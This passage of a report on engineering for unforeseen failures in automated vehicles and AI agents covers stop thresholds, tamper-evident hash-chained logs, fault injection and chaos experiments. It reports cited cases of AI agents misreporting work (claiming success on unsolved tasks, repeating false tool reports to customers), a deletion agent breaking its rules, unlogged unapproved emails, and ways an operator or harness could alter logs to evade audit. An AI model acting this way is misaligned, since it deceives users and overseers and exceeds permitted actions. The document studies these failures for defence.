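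3. After 5 seconds, one of those four reaches safety. The share falls to 60% × 3/4, or 45%.

Ignoring the two interrupted runs would give 37.5%, and assuming that they stayed unsafe would give 50%. The method works only if the interruptions are unrelated to how well the runs were going. If a tester ends the runs that look most dangerous, the estimate will be too optimistic. A run that ends in a crash counts as one that never reached safety, not as a censored run, because its outcome is known.

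### Averages and slow cases

Suppose engineers compare two designs for a machine that must reach a safe state within 5 seconds. Design A takes 1 second in 98% of failures and 40 seconds in the other 2%. Design B takes 2 seconds in 95% of failures and 3 seconds in the other 5%.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 s | 2 s |
| Average | 1.78 s | 2.05 s |
| 99th percentile | 40 s | 3 s |
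| Failures that miss the deadline | 2% | None |

Design A has the better median and average, but it misses the deadline in one failure out of 50. Design B always meets it, so B is the better choice if missing the deadline could kill someone. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of delays, including the worst quantiles.

The average time to a safe state is still useful when damage accumulates at a steady rate and no single loss is catastrophic. At 468 files a second, design A would lose about 830 files per failure on average and design B about 960. A company with good backups could reasonably prefer A. But in its slow cases A would lose about 18,700 files, while B would never lose more than about 1,400.

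Measuring the slow cases takes many tests. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need about 300 independent tests with no late response to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of responses meet a deadline.

### Return to service is not safety

Companies that run online services often track mean time to recovery, or MTTR. They usually measure until customers can use the service again, which may be long after the system became safe. Measured this way, New Horizons' three-day recovery would look slow, even though safe mode protected the probe in the meantime.

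The opposite error, treating a fast recovery as a safe one, is more dangerous. An agent that crashes after making a payment can be running again within seconds, but if it restarts from an old checkpoint it may pay again, as the agent in *ACRFence* did. At PocketOS, faster recovery would have spared customers much of the disruption, but it would not have reduced the amount deleted.

MTTR is also an average, so it can hide slow cases. Operators can still use it to plan staffing and backups, as long as they measure time to safety separately. For software updates, Wang and colleagues propose counting a rollback as successful only if it restores the earlier trusted combination of components, passes a test defined in advance and meets the recovery deadline.

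### When should a system stop itself?

An automatic shutdown avoids the delay of asking a person, but it also acts on false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent if it is, and *S* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

*pH* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*H*

Suppose that stopping the invented shop's refund agent costs $50 in staff time and delayed refunds, and that a prompt stop during a real failure prevents an average loss of $8,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 0.6%. Even if only one alarm in 100 is real, stopping every time costs $5,000 per 100 alarms and prevents $8,000 of losses.

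It may be cheaper still to ask a person first. Checking an alarm for a time *w* allows *prw* of additional damage on average and avoids a false stop with probability 1 − *p*. If the check itself costs nothing and always gives the right answer, it is better than an immediate stop when

*prw* < (1 − *p*)*S*

Suppose the agent pays one wrong refund of $100 a minute and a person needs five minutes to check. With *p* = 1%, waiting on average costs $5 and saves $49.50 in unnecessary stops, so the shop should check before stopping the agent. The deletion script finished in 103 seconds, so a five-minute check would have come too late. A system like that should pause automatically and let a person decide whether to resume.

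For physical machines, *S* can include injuries. A false emergency stop on a motorway may cause a crash, so the car needs stronger evidence before stopping than before slowing down. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each mode on the ladder of safe degradation. If one alarm can stop a whole fleet, *S* must also include blocked streets and delayed ambulances.

*H* is the hardest number to estimate for an unanticipated failure, since nobody knows in advance what the failure will do. The blast radius gives an upper limit on *H*. Setting *H* to the refund agent's daily limit of $20,000 lowers the threshold to 0.25%, which leads to more stops. Wang and colleagues warn that a system can avoid hazards by stopping on every task and still be of little use. They recommend reporting completed tasks and unnecessary interventions alongside safety.

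Engineers can reduce false stops by requiring more evidence, but this delays detection somewhat. With CUSUM, for example, making false alarms 100 times rarer can increase detection time by only about half. If detecting the deletion script took 7.5 seconds instead of 5, the script would delete about 1,170 more files before it stopped.

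## What evidence must survive the failure?

A system that stops in time can fail the same way the next day unless its engineers find out what went wrong. If they expect a bearing to wear out, they can decide in advance to record its temperature and vibration, which may be enough. But nobody knows beforehand which variable will matter in an unanticipated failure.

A camera showed the pedestrian's legs, but a log of the objects that Cruise's software tracked would have left them out. At Google's data centre, the voltage readings made sense only alongside the position of a circuit breaker. The record therefore has to include raw inputs as well as the software's interpretation of them, because the interpretation may have failed.

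### What to keep

| | Automated vehicle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Unprocessed camera, lidar and other sensor data | Instructions, documents the agent read and full replies from its tools |
| Versions | Driving software, maps and sensor calibration | Model, settings, tool definitions, permissions and memory |
| Commands | Requested steering, braking and acceleration | Every tool call with its exact arguments |
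| Confirmed effects | Measured movement and wheel speed | Records held by the payment service or mail server |
| Monitor outputs | Scores, alarms and changes of mode | Policy checks, approvals, alarms and blocked actions |
| Shared clock | One time source for all sensors and computers | One time source, plus an identifier linking each request to its effect |

Commands and effects need separate entries because they can differ. A car may request braking at 6 m/s² but achieve 3 m/s² on a slippery road. For agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) similarly separates the action the model proposed, the command that ran and what changed as a result. Its other five fields cover policy checks, human approval, the sources the agent used, the code versions and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly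 because some providers may forbid logging it. Investigators of an unforeseen failure might still want to search that reasoning for clues.

Some agents also rewrite their own memory, tools or procedures as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that information that was harmless in one task can later influence another with more authority. To trace such a failure, investigators need to know where the information came from and when the agent saved and reused it.

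Synchronized clocks matter because the explanation of a failure often depends on the order of events. Cruise's car stood still for 0.05 seconds before it moved off. If two computers' clocks had differed by a tenth of a second, their combined records could have shown the car moving off before it stopped.

### A chain of three entries

PocketOS lost access to its data and backups because one command removed both. To keep evidence from being lost the same way, engineers send each log entry to a machine outside the failure domain. That machine accepts new entries but rejects requests to change or delete old ones, which makes the log append-only.

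A hash chain helps to show whether somebody altered the log anyway. Each entry's cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *i* ‖ entry<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the program joins the pieces together. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses this form. Here is a chain for the invented shop's refund agent, with hashes shortened to four characters:

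| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 1041 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $100 | 7c1e | b852 |
| 3 | Email the customer | b852 | 29fa |

Suppose someone tries to hide what happened:

1. They change the refund to $10. The hash calculated from entry 2 is now 4d07, which doesn't match the stored b852.
2. They replace the stored hash with 4d07. Entry 3 still contains b852 as the previous hash, so the check fails there.
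3. They recalculate entry 3 as well, and the chain now ends in e613. Every link is valid, and only a copy of the original last hash, 29fa, held somewhere else reveals the change.
4. They restore the original chain and delete entry 3 instead. Entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain too, so the checker needs an outside copy of the last hash and the number of entries.

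Now suppose the agent made a second refund that never reached the log. The entries are still numbered 1 to 3 with no gap, every link is valid and the last hash matches the outside copy. Checking the chain can detect changes to what the program recorded, but not events it never recorded.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the changes to the last entry. Storing a separate fingerprint for every batch of 100 entries revealed the other two. To detect two conflicting versions of the log, each valid by itself, they had to publish the fingerprints on a public blockchain. On an inexpensive network, this would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

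A company can also send the fingerprints to an auditor or a timestamping service, provided everyone who may later dispute the record trusts it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that keeping them in another log the company controls is weaker, because outsiders still have to trust the operator. In either case, publishing in batches leaves the most recent entries unprotected. At one entry a second and 100 entries per batch, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history before the next fingerprint is published.

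### Events that never reached the log

In most AI agents, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, called a harness, also writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness omit a model's reply from the record in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Because of this problem or one like it, 19 of its 28 runs with one model produced records that looked orderly but were incomplete. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

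Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, an AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

Comparing two logs worked much better. The researchers kept a second log, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. Differences between the logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3.6%.

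Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that some independent record is necessary. For example, an agent might be allowed to send emails only with a person's approval. In one possible history, it sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so a check that reads only this log must give the same answer, even if the log is signed. A record kept by a mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through would distinguish the two histories.

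Even two records may not show what happened. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented examples, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. In another, the company has lost the server log that should contain an approval. The lack of a surviving approval doesn't prove that nobody gave one, so Zhao and colleagues call the case undecidable. One proven violation would refute the claim that a person approved every email, but supporting the claim requires evidence about all of them.

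### Measuring the evidence

Engineers can measure in advance how good the evidence from a failure is likely to be:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the actions in an independent record that also appear in the log |
| Integrity | Share of deliberate alterations that a check reveals |
| Time covered | How far back the record reaches before the failure |
| Durability delay | Time from an event until its entry would survive a crash |
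| Reconstruction | Whether someone who was not there can establish what happened, and in what order |

In Zhao and colleagues' email example, completeness is 75% if the agent sent the fourth email and 100% if a person did. An engineer who doesn't know who sent it can report only a range of 75% to 100%.

The durability delay depends on how often a program flushes its log, meaning how often it writes entries from memory to permanent storage. If it flushes every 10 seconds, a crash at a random moment loses between 0 and 10 seconds of entries, or 5 seconds on average. Investigators usually need these final seconds before the crash most. If the failure began 4 seconds before the crash, there is a 60% chance that the last flush came before the failure began, and the log would then contain no record of it.

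Flushing the log to storage after every entry keeps recent entries from being lost in a crash, but it can slow a busy system. A reasonable compromise is to flush before every action that is hard to undo and to batch the rest. The agent system ESAA logs an event before any irreversible effect, so if the machine crashes, investigators at least know what the system was about to do.

How far back the record should go depends on the type of data. For a collision, half a minute of camera images may be enough. Versions and settings need a much longer history, since CrowdStrike's fault was five months old when it caused a crash, and part of Knight Capital's dated from 2005.

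Engineers can test whether a record is enough to reconstruct a failure by giving it to someone who did not see the run and asking what happened. In a study by Dai and colleagues, three AI readers identified the fault in 74–91% of runs when they had the agent's record, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. A plausible reconstruction can still rest on a false record, so engineers also have to measure its completeness and integrity.

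### Stop now or save the memory first?

Turning off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of an attacker's program or of the instructions an agent was following. But the failure may continue while the memory is being copied. If the copy takes 20 seconds, the refund agent that pays one wrong refund of $100 a minute loses another $33 on average, and the script that deleted 48,218 files would delete about 9,360 more.

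Operators can often avoid this choice by pausing the program instead of ending it. A paused program can't act, but its memory remains intact. The operator then blocks the program's credentials and network access, copies its memory to another machine, and only then shuts the program down. Pausing a whole virtual machine, where possible, also freezes any helper programs the agent started. The operator still has to check outside services for requests sent before the pause.

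Pausing the machine can't preserve evidence if it loses power or the failure has disabled the pause command. If the system sends log entries to an outside recorder throughout the run, less evidence remains to be saved at the end. In a vehicle, the recorder can have its own small battery so that it keeps running after a crash or an emergency shutdown.

Many vehicle recorders save detailed data only around a trigger, such as a detected collision. Otherwise, they keep just the last few seconds and continuously overwrite them. An unanticipated failure may not set off a trigger designed for known failures, so the data about it may be overwritten. It helps if the recorder also saves data whenever an alarm goes off, the system switches to a fallback, or a passenger or remote staff member presses a button.

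### The agent's account is a claim

An account like the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules can direct investigators to the right file, but they still have to check each statement against another record. Jarmak reports that, in a set of 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work in all of its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

A written account can also mislead people about approvals. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the agent's chat program recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a journalist. The separate server that issues permissions had a complete log for the period, with no approval for that email. The chat entry shows only that the program logged a confirmation under that user's name, not that the user gave the required permission or understood what the email contained.

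An AI reader may miss a false passage in a record unless investigators ask whether the record is faithful. Dai and colleagues asked an AI reader about 14 records that each contained an invented sentence. It flagged all 14 when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. Labelling every passage with the program that wrote it makes this mistake easier to avoid.

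### Why replay may not reproduce the run

Engineers often investigate ordinary software by running it again with the same inputs. A language model may produce different output the second time because many systems pick each word partly at random. Even without deliberate randomness, small differences in how the provider's computers group and round their calculations can change a word. The provider may also have replaced the model, and websites and databases may return different replies.

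Small chances of making a different decision add up over a long task. If an agent has a 98% chance of repeating each of 50 decisions, given that it has repeated all the earlier ones, the chance of reproducing the whole run is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%.

Investigators can replay the recorded outputs of the model and its tools without calling either again, as ESAA does when it rebuilds a project from its event log. Such a replay can show what the surrounding software did with each output, but not why the model produced it. Running the model again many times shows how often it makes the same choice in similar conditions.

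### Aircraft, cars and the AI Act

Aviation has the longest experience with recorders that must survive an accident. An airliner's flight data recorder usually records hundreds of measurements and keeps at least the last 25 hours. A second recorder captures sound in the cockpit. Both sit in casings built to withstand impact, fire and deep water.

Investigators can lose even a protected recording if nobody stops the recorder in time. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone secured it. International rules now call for 25 hours of cockpit sound on newly built large airliners.

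The rules for cars and AI systems require less:

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU AI Act, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Cars with automated lane keeping | High-risk AI systems |
| Records | A fixed list of events, with the time, the reason and the software version | Events over the system's lifetime, with no general list |
| Retention | Until newer entries replace the oldest | At least six months, under related articles |
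| Protection | Readable after a crash and without main power, protected against manipulation | No particular technical method |
| Date | This version in force since January 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

Under Regulation 157, a vehicle rule from the United Nations commission UNECE, the recorded events include switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, a detected collision, a minimum risk manoeuvre and a severe failure. These records help establish who was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, the group developing the recorder saw this as a main purpose, along with monitoring overall safety, and regarded liability as secondary.

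In the Cruise crash, such a recorder would have logged the collision and any minimum risk manoeuvre, but not the image of the pedestrian's legs. The regulation also allows a timing error of one second in either direction, so two compliant recorders could disagree by two seconds, which is longer than the interval between the impact and the car moving off again. Each recorder must at least show the order of its own entries when they have the same timestamp.

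According to GlobalAutoRegs, the newer UN rules for fully automated driving require a recorder that also stores sensor information and the vehicle's motion around a triggering event. A correction to the draft required camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. If the impact had been the only trigger in the Cruise crash, the images would have covered the first sign of danger, 4.8 seconds before impact, but not the car's final stop, 8.8 seconds after it. The 7-second limits may have changed, because the version adopted in June 2026 amended the recording requirements.

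These rules take two legal forms, and one of them, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of participating countries object.

The EU AI Act's logging duty is broader but less specific. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

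Zhao and colleagues observe that Article 12 requires logs but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore keep a log that only its own agent writes, which would have the weakness that Dai and colleagues found. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but two relevant ones were still awaiting approval in September 2026.

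Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less after a death. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This protects evidence that a quick repair might destroy, though engineers can still stop the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so the Article will probably have little effect before then.

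A duty to report evidence matters as well as a duty to record it, because a company may hold good evidence and disclose only part of it. Cruise did this when its first reports to federal regulators left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

### Privacy, cost and how long to wait

Recording everything forever would be expensive and intrusive. If a car's sensors produce 1 GB a second, eight hours of driving fill 28.8 TB, but a buffer of the last 30 seconds needs only 30 GB. CLEPA, the car suppliers' association, whose members have an interest in lighter requirements, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs.

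Text takes much less storage space. An entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system takes 512 bytes, so a million entries need about half a gigabyte. Full documents and web pages take more space and are more likely to contain personal information.

Vehicle rules protect privacy partly by leaving data out. UN Regulation 160 (EUR-Lex), which covers ordinary crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Without a date or location, investigators have a harder time linking a recording to a software update or a badly marked junction. When they read both recorders together, Regulation 157 lets the recorder replace the date and time with the number of seconds before the crash, if national law requires it. This compromise preserves the order of events.

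Engineers can reconcile an append-only log with a person's right to have data erased by encrypting the contents and chaining only their fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* clears the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, so the log still shows what was decided. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, so an auditor can read three entries out of a thousand without seeing the rest. To erase an entry permanently, the operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key from which the entry's key derives. The researchers leave open whether this satisfies European privacy law, which may depend on what the remaining data reveal.

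Deleting logs also removes evidence of failures that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record before anyone looked for it. Full inputs may be too expensive or sensitive to keep that long for every run, but a company can keep versions, tool calls and confirmed effects for several years. It can save full inputs whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and also for a random sample of ordinary runs, because some failures never trigger an alarm.

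## How can a design be tested against failures nobody listed?

However many tests engineers write for particular failures, those tests cover only failures someone has thought of. Engineers can get around this by injecting the effects of failures instead of their causes. This works for the same reason that a barrier can limit damage whatever its cause. To test the invented shop's payment service, for example, an engineer needs only a program that sends wrong requests in place of the refund agent.

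The list of effects stays short because one component can affect another only through the connection between them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of an AI agent's tools into six kinds. A reply can be slightly wrong, completely wrong, in the wrong format, replaced by an error message, late or missing. A cut cable, a crashed server and a programming mistake each show up as one of these, so nobody has to predict the cause.

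For the shop, the tests could include:

| Injected effect | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary refund requests replace the agent's own | The payment service pays out no more than $20,000 a day |
| The payment service stops replying | The agent stops without repeating a refund |
| Order records show wrong amounts | An alarm goes off before the tenth wrong refund |
| The agent's credential stops working halfway through an exchange | The shop completes the charge, refunds it or marks it as unresolved |

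In each test, the engineer also checks that the agent's log matches the payment service's records. A Simplex design should be safe whatever its complex controller commands, so sending arbitrary commands tests this directly. Jäger and colleagues did so by reversing their delivery robot's steering.

The list of effects can also have gaps. For example, Iannillo and colleagues' injector cannot truncate a reply, although real tools sometimes return only part of a result.

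### Running a fault-injection test

Engineers inject faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. A test has five steps:

1. **State the claim.** Jarmak recommends doing this before the test, so that nobody can adjust the claim to fit the result. An example is "After a crash at any point, the customer pays exactly once."
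2. **Run the system without a fault.** Iannillo and colleagues also ran their injector with every message passing through unchanged, to confirm that the injector itself did no harm.
3. **Inject one effect at a chosen moment.** A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can do this at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It marks the affected step in the record.
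4. **Measure the response.** The engineer compares the damage, the alarm, the time to a safe state and the surviving evidence with the limits set in advance.
5. **Repeat at other moments.** Jarmak kills a coding agent at five points, from before it starts work until after it has saved the result.

### Distorting what a car perceives

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information that passes from a simulated car's perception software to its driving software. The car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without distortions and 9,661 times with the injector switched on. Overall, the injector roughly tripled the odds of a collision, which were between 1% and 2% without it:

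| Distortion | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

These figures understate the danger of a distortion when one occurs. In half of the test conditions, the program determined at random, once per run, whether to distort anything, with a 1% to 50% chance of doing so. About four-fifths of those runs therefore had no distortion.

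Small changes to a distortion could greatly change the odds of a collision. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them by about three-quarters. An engineer who tested only distortions of the third vehicle might conclude that the car handled them well.

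### Searching for the dangerous moments

Most faults do no harm at most moments, so injecting them at random can waste a lot of time. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car on a motorway when another vehicle moves in front of it. The car's safety margin, which is the free distance ahead minus the distance it needs to stop, falls from 20 m to 2 m. If a fault triples the throttle command at that moment, the car crashes.

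Researchers listed 98,400 possible faults in a driving system, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. They instead built a statistical model of how errors spread through the system and used it to look for faults that would turn a positive safety margin negative. The model selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them proved hazardous. Those 460 all occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

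By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search. If the random faults had come from the same list as the searched ones, about 23 of the 5,000 should have been hazardous. But many of the random faults were single flipped bits in the processor, which the driving software usually corrected within a fraction of a second.

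Random injection found more in a later study. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, flipped two bits in one of the stored numbers, or weights, of a driving network. They compared randomly chosen weights with the 50 that mattered most to the network's accuracy:

| Driving system | Hazards, random weights | Hazards, most important weights |
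|---|---|---|
| LBC, a fully autonomous research system | 5.9% | 14% |
| OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system | 2.6% | 22.7% |

The results of the targeted tests show where the systems are weak but not how often they would fail on the road, because natural bit flips are no more likely to hit important weights than other weights. The tests also revealed a problem with OpenPilot's alarm. OpenPilot returned control to the driver in 21.4% of the random tests and 18.3% of the targeted ones, even though hazards were almost nine times as common in the latter.

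### Giving AI agents faulty tools

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They ran 1,350 trials with two open models and three kinds of agent software. When the tools failed, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The larger model still completed 91% of its faulted runs and the smaller one 96%, so a company that monitored only task completion would have missed most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the data do not rule out a modest advantage. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs counted as faulted, in some cases because the agent answered from memory without using a tool. Excluding these runs increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%.

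Such tests are harder to interpret than to run. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked an agent's change to an airline reservation while the tool reported success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, usually by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

Most of the agents had not seen any evidence against the report when they relied on it. The agent looked at the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in only 17 of the 101 runs. In 27 it looked afterwards, and in 57 it never looked. The model GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation again before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30.

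Part of the difference came from the surrounding software. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, and the number of agents that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. A designer could therefore reduce this failure without changing the model by making the software automatically read back every change.

### Experiments on a live service

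In chaos engineering, a practice that grew out of Netflix's work, engineers inject failures into a running service to find out whether it keeps working. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the movement's own statement, strongly recommends experimenting on real traffic. Real traffic is more varied than test traffic, so a test system never behaves quite like the real one.

*Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes an experiment on Netflix's bookmark service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, such as the number of videos that start each second. They predict that it will stay normal if the bookmark service fails, then try to disprove this by making every request to the service fail for a small group of users. A control group has no injected failures. If far fewer videos start in the first group than in the control group, the prediction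 was wrong and the engineers have found a weakness.

The experiment can itself cause an accident. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* points out that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps. Netflix therefore limits the damage in several ways. An example in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) lasts 30 minutes and sends 0.15% of requests to servers with the fault, 0.15% to a control group and the rest to the normal servers. According to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), the company also follows these rules:

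- Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- Software stops an experiment early if it harms customers too much.
- All the experiments running at once may affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.
- No experiment runs while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region.

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reports that some practitioners still have reservations about live experiments and recommend using a separate copy of the system or starting very small. A failed bookmark delays a viewer by a few seconds, but a robotaxi company cannot safely disable the brakes on even 0.15% of its journeys, so it has to use simulators and closed tracks, which are less realistic.

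### Holding out whole classes of failure

Engineers often use injected failures both to tune a monitor and to test it. Suppose they have 1,000 faulty runs, 100 from each of ten kinds of failure. If they choose 800 at random for tuning and test on the other 200, every kind of failure in the test will also have been used in tuning, so the score will measure only how well the monitor detects familiar kinds of failure.

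Injected failures make this problem worse because they can be nearly identical. Iannillo and colleagues delay every late reply by 30 seconds. A monitor tuned on some of these delays could learn to flag only 30-second delays, score perfectly when tested on the others and still miss a delay of 20 seconds.

A fairer test leaves out a whole kind of failure. If there are ten kinds, the engineers tune the monitor on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each kind has been left out once. They must choose the alarm threshold and the monitor's design without looking at the omitted kind. Closely related kinds, such as a late reply and a missing one, must be left out together, or the monitor will have been tuned on failures very similar to those in the test.

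The difference can be large. On a withheld robot skill in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than flagging runs at random.

A monitor that detects all ten omitted kinds of failure in 1,000 runs has passed only ten trials, one for each kind. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 26% of kinds. The ten are also failures that somebody thought of, whereas that bound assumes a random sample of the failures that could happen. If engineers use the results to improve the monitor, they need new kinds of failure for the next test.

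### How likely is the next failure to be new?

A company can estimate from its own incident records how often it will be surprised. Suppose it has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 14 are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ incidents that are the only one of their kind / all incidents = 14/200 = 7%

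We can see why by removing one of the 200 incidents at random. There is a 7% chance that it is one of the 14, in which case the other 199 include none of its kind. The removed incident is equivalent to the next incident after a record of 199, and the probability would be almost the same after a record of 200.

The estimate is imprecise with so few incidents. If another ten kinds had each occurred exactly twice, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Good–Turing is also least useful when surprises are very rare. If no kind had occurred only once, it would give 0%, but unseen kinds could still exist. Ohannessian and Mossel's proof applies here. It shows that no estimate can always have a small error relative to the true probability, though an estimate can still be within a few percentage points.

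The method works only if incidents are independent, occur under unchanged conditions and are sorted consistently. If a shared outage stops 100 cars and the company records 100 incidents instead of one, the estimate falls from 7% to about 5% even though the cars are no safer. If engineers describe every incident in such detail that no two match, the estimate rises to 100%.

A software update can make the old figure of 7% badly wrong, even if it improves the system. Suppose an update repaired every kind of failure in the record and introduced no new ones. Incidents would fall by about 93%, but every remaining incident would be of a kind not in the record. A real update may also add faults, so the company should start a new count for each version.

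The estimate does not measure severity either. A company with one incident a week could expect a new kind about every 14 weeks, but could not tell whether that would be a scratched bumper or a fatal crash.

### Arguing for safety outside the operating domain

An automated vehicle can meet conditions its designers excluded, such as a flash flood. The University of York's Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, devote the seventh stage of their method to such cases. The developer has to support three claims with evidence: the system recognises when it is leaving its operating domain, it remains sufficiently safe outside, and it crosses the boundary safely in both directions. The work proceeds as follows:

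1. **Describe the conditions outside.** Engineers list how they differ from those inside and look for hazards. A drone blown out to sea, for example, should not try to land as usual.
2. **Test whether the system recognises the boundary.** It has to do so when approaching and crossing from either side. In each case, the engineers ask whether recognition could be late, early or mistaken, and whether the system could switch back and forth.
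3. **Examine the transitions.** The system may be inside or outside the domain, with its autonomy on or off. Switching autonomy on outside the domain should never happen.
4. **Choose a strategy that minimises the risk.** A submarine that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car cannot leave bad weather so easily.
5. **Verify the strategy and write the argument.** Each claim refers to the tests and analyses that support it.

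A system often has to recognise the boundary of its domain indirectly. A car may have no instrument to measure rainfall, but it can treat the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as the limit. Engineers can also set the boundary below the design limit, so a drone designed for winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its boundary.

Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

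Engineers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine, so their analysis can still miss failures nobody listed. Fault injection can help. For example, a tester can make a car's rain sensor report dry weather during a storm and check whether the car slows down for some other reason, such as poor visibility. This test covers a broken sensor, a software fault and a kind of rain that the sensor cannot detect.

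### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen although every component does what its designers intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these by treating safety as a problem of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. Waymo's difficulties in the San Francisco power cut show how its four steps work:

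1. **Define the losses and hazards.** One loss is an ambulance that arrives too late. The hazard is a group of robotaxis blocking a junction.
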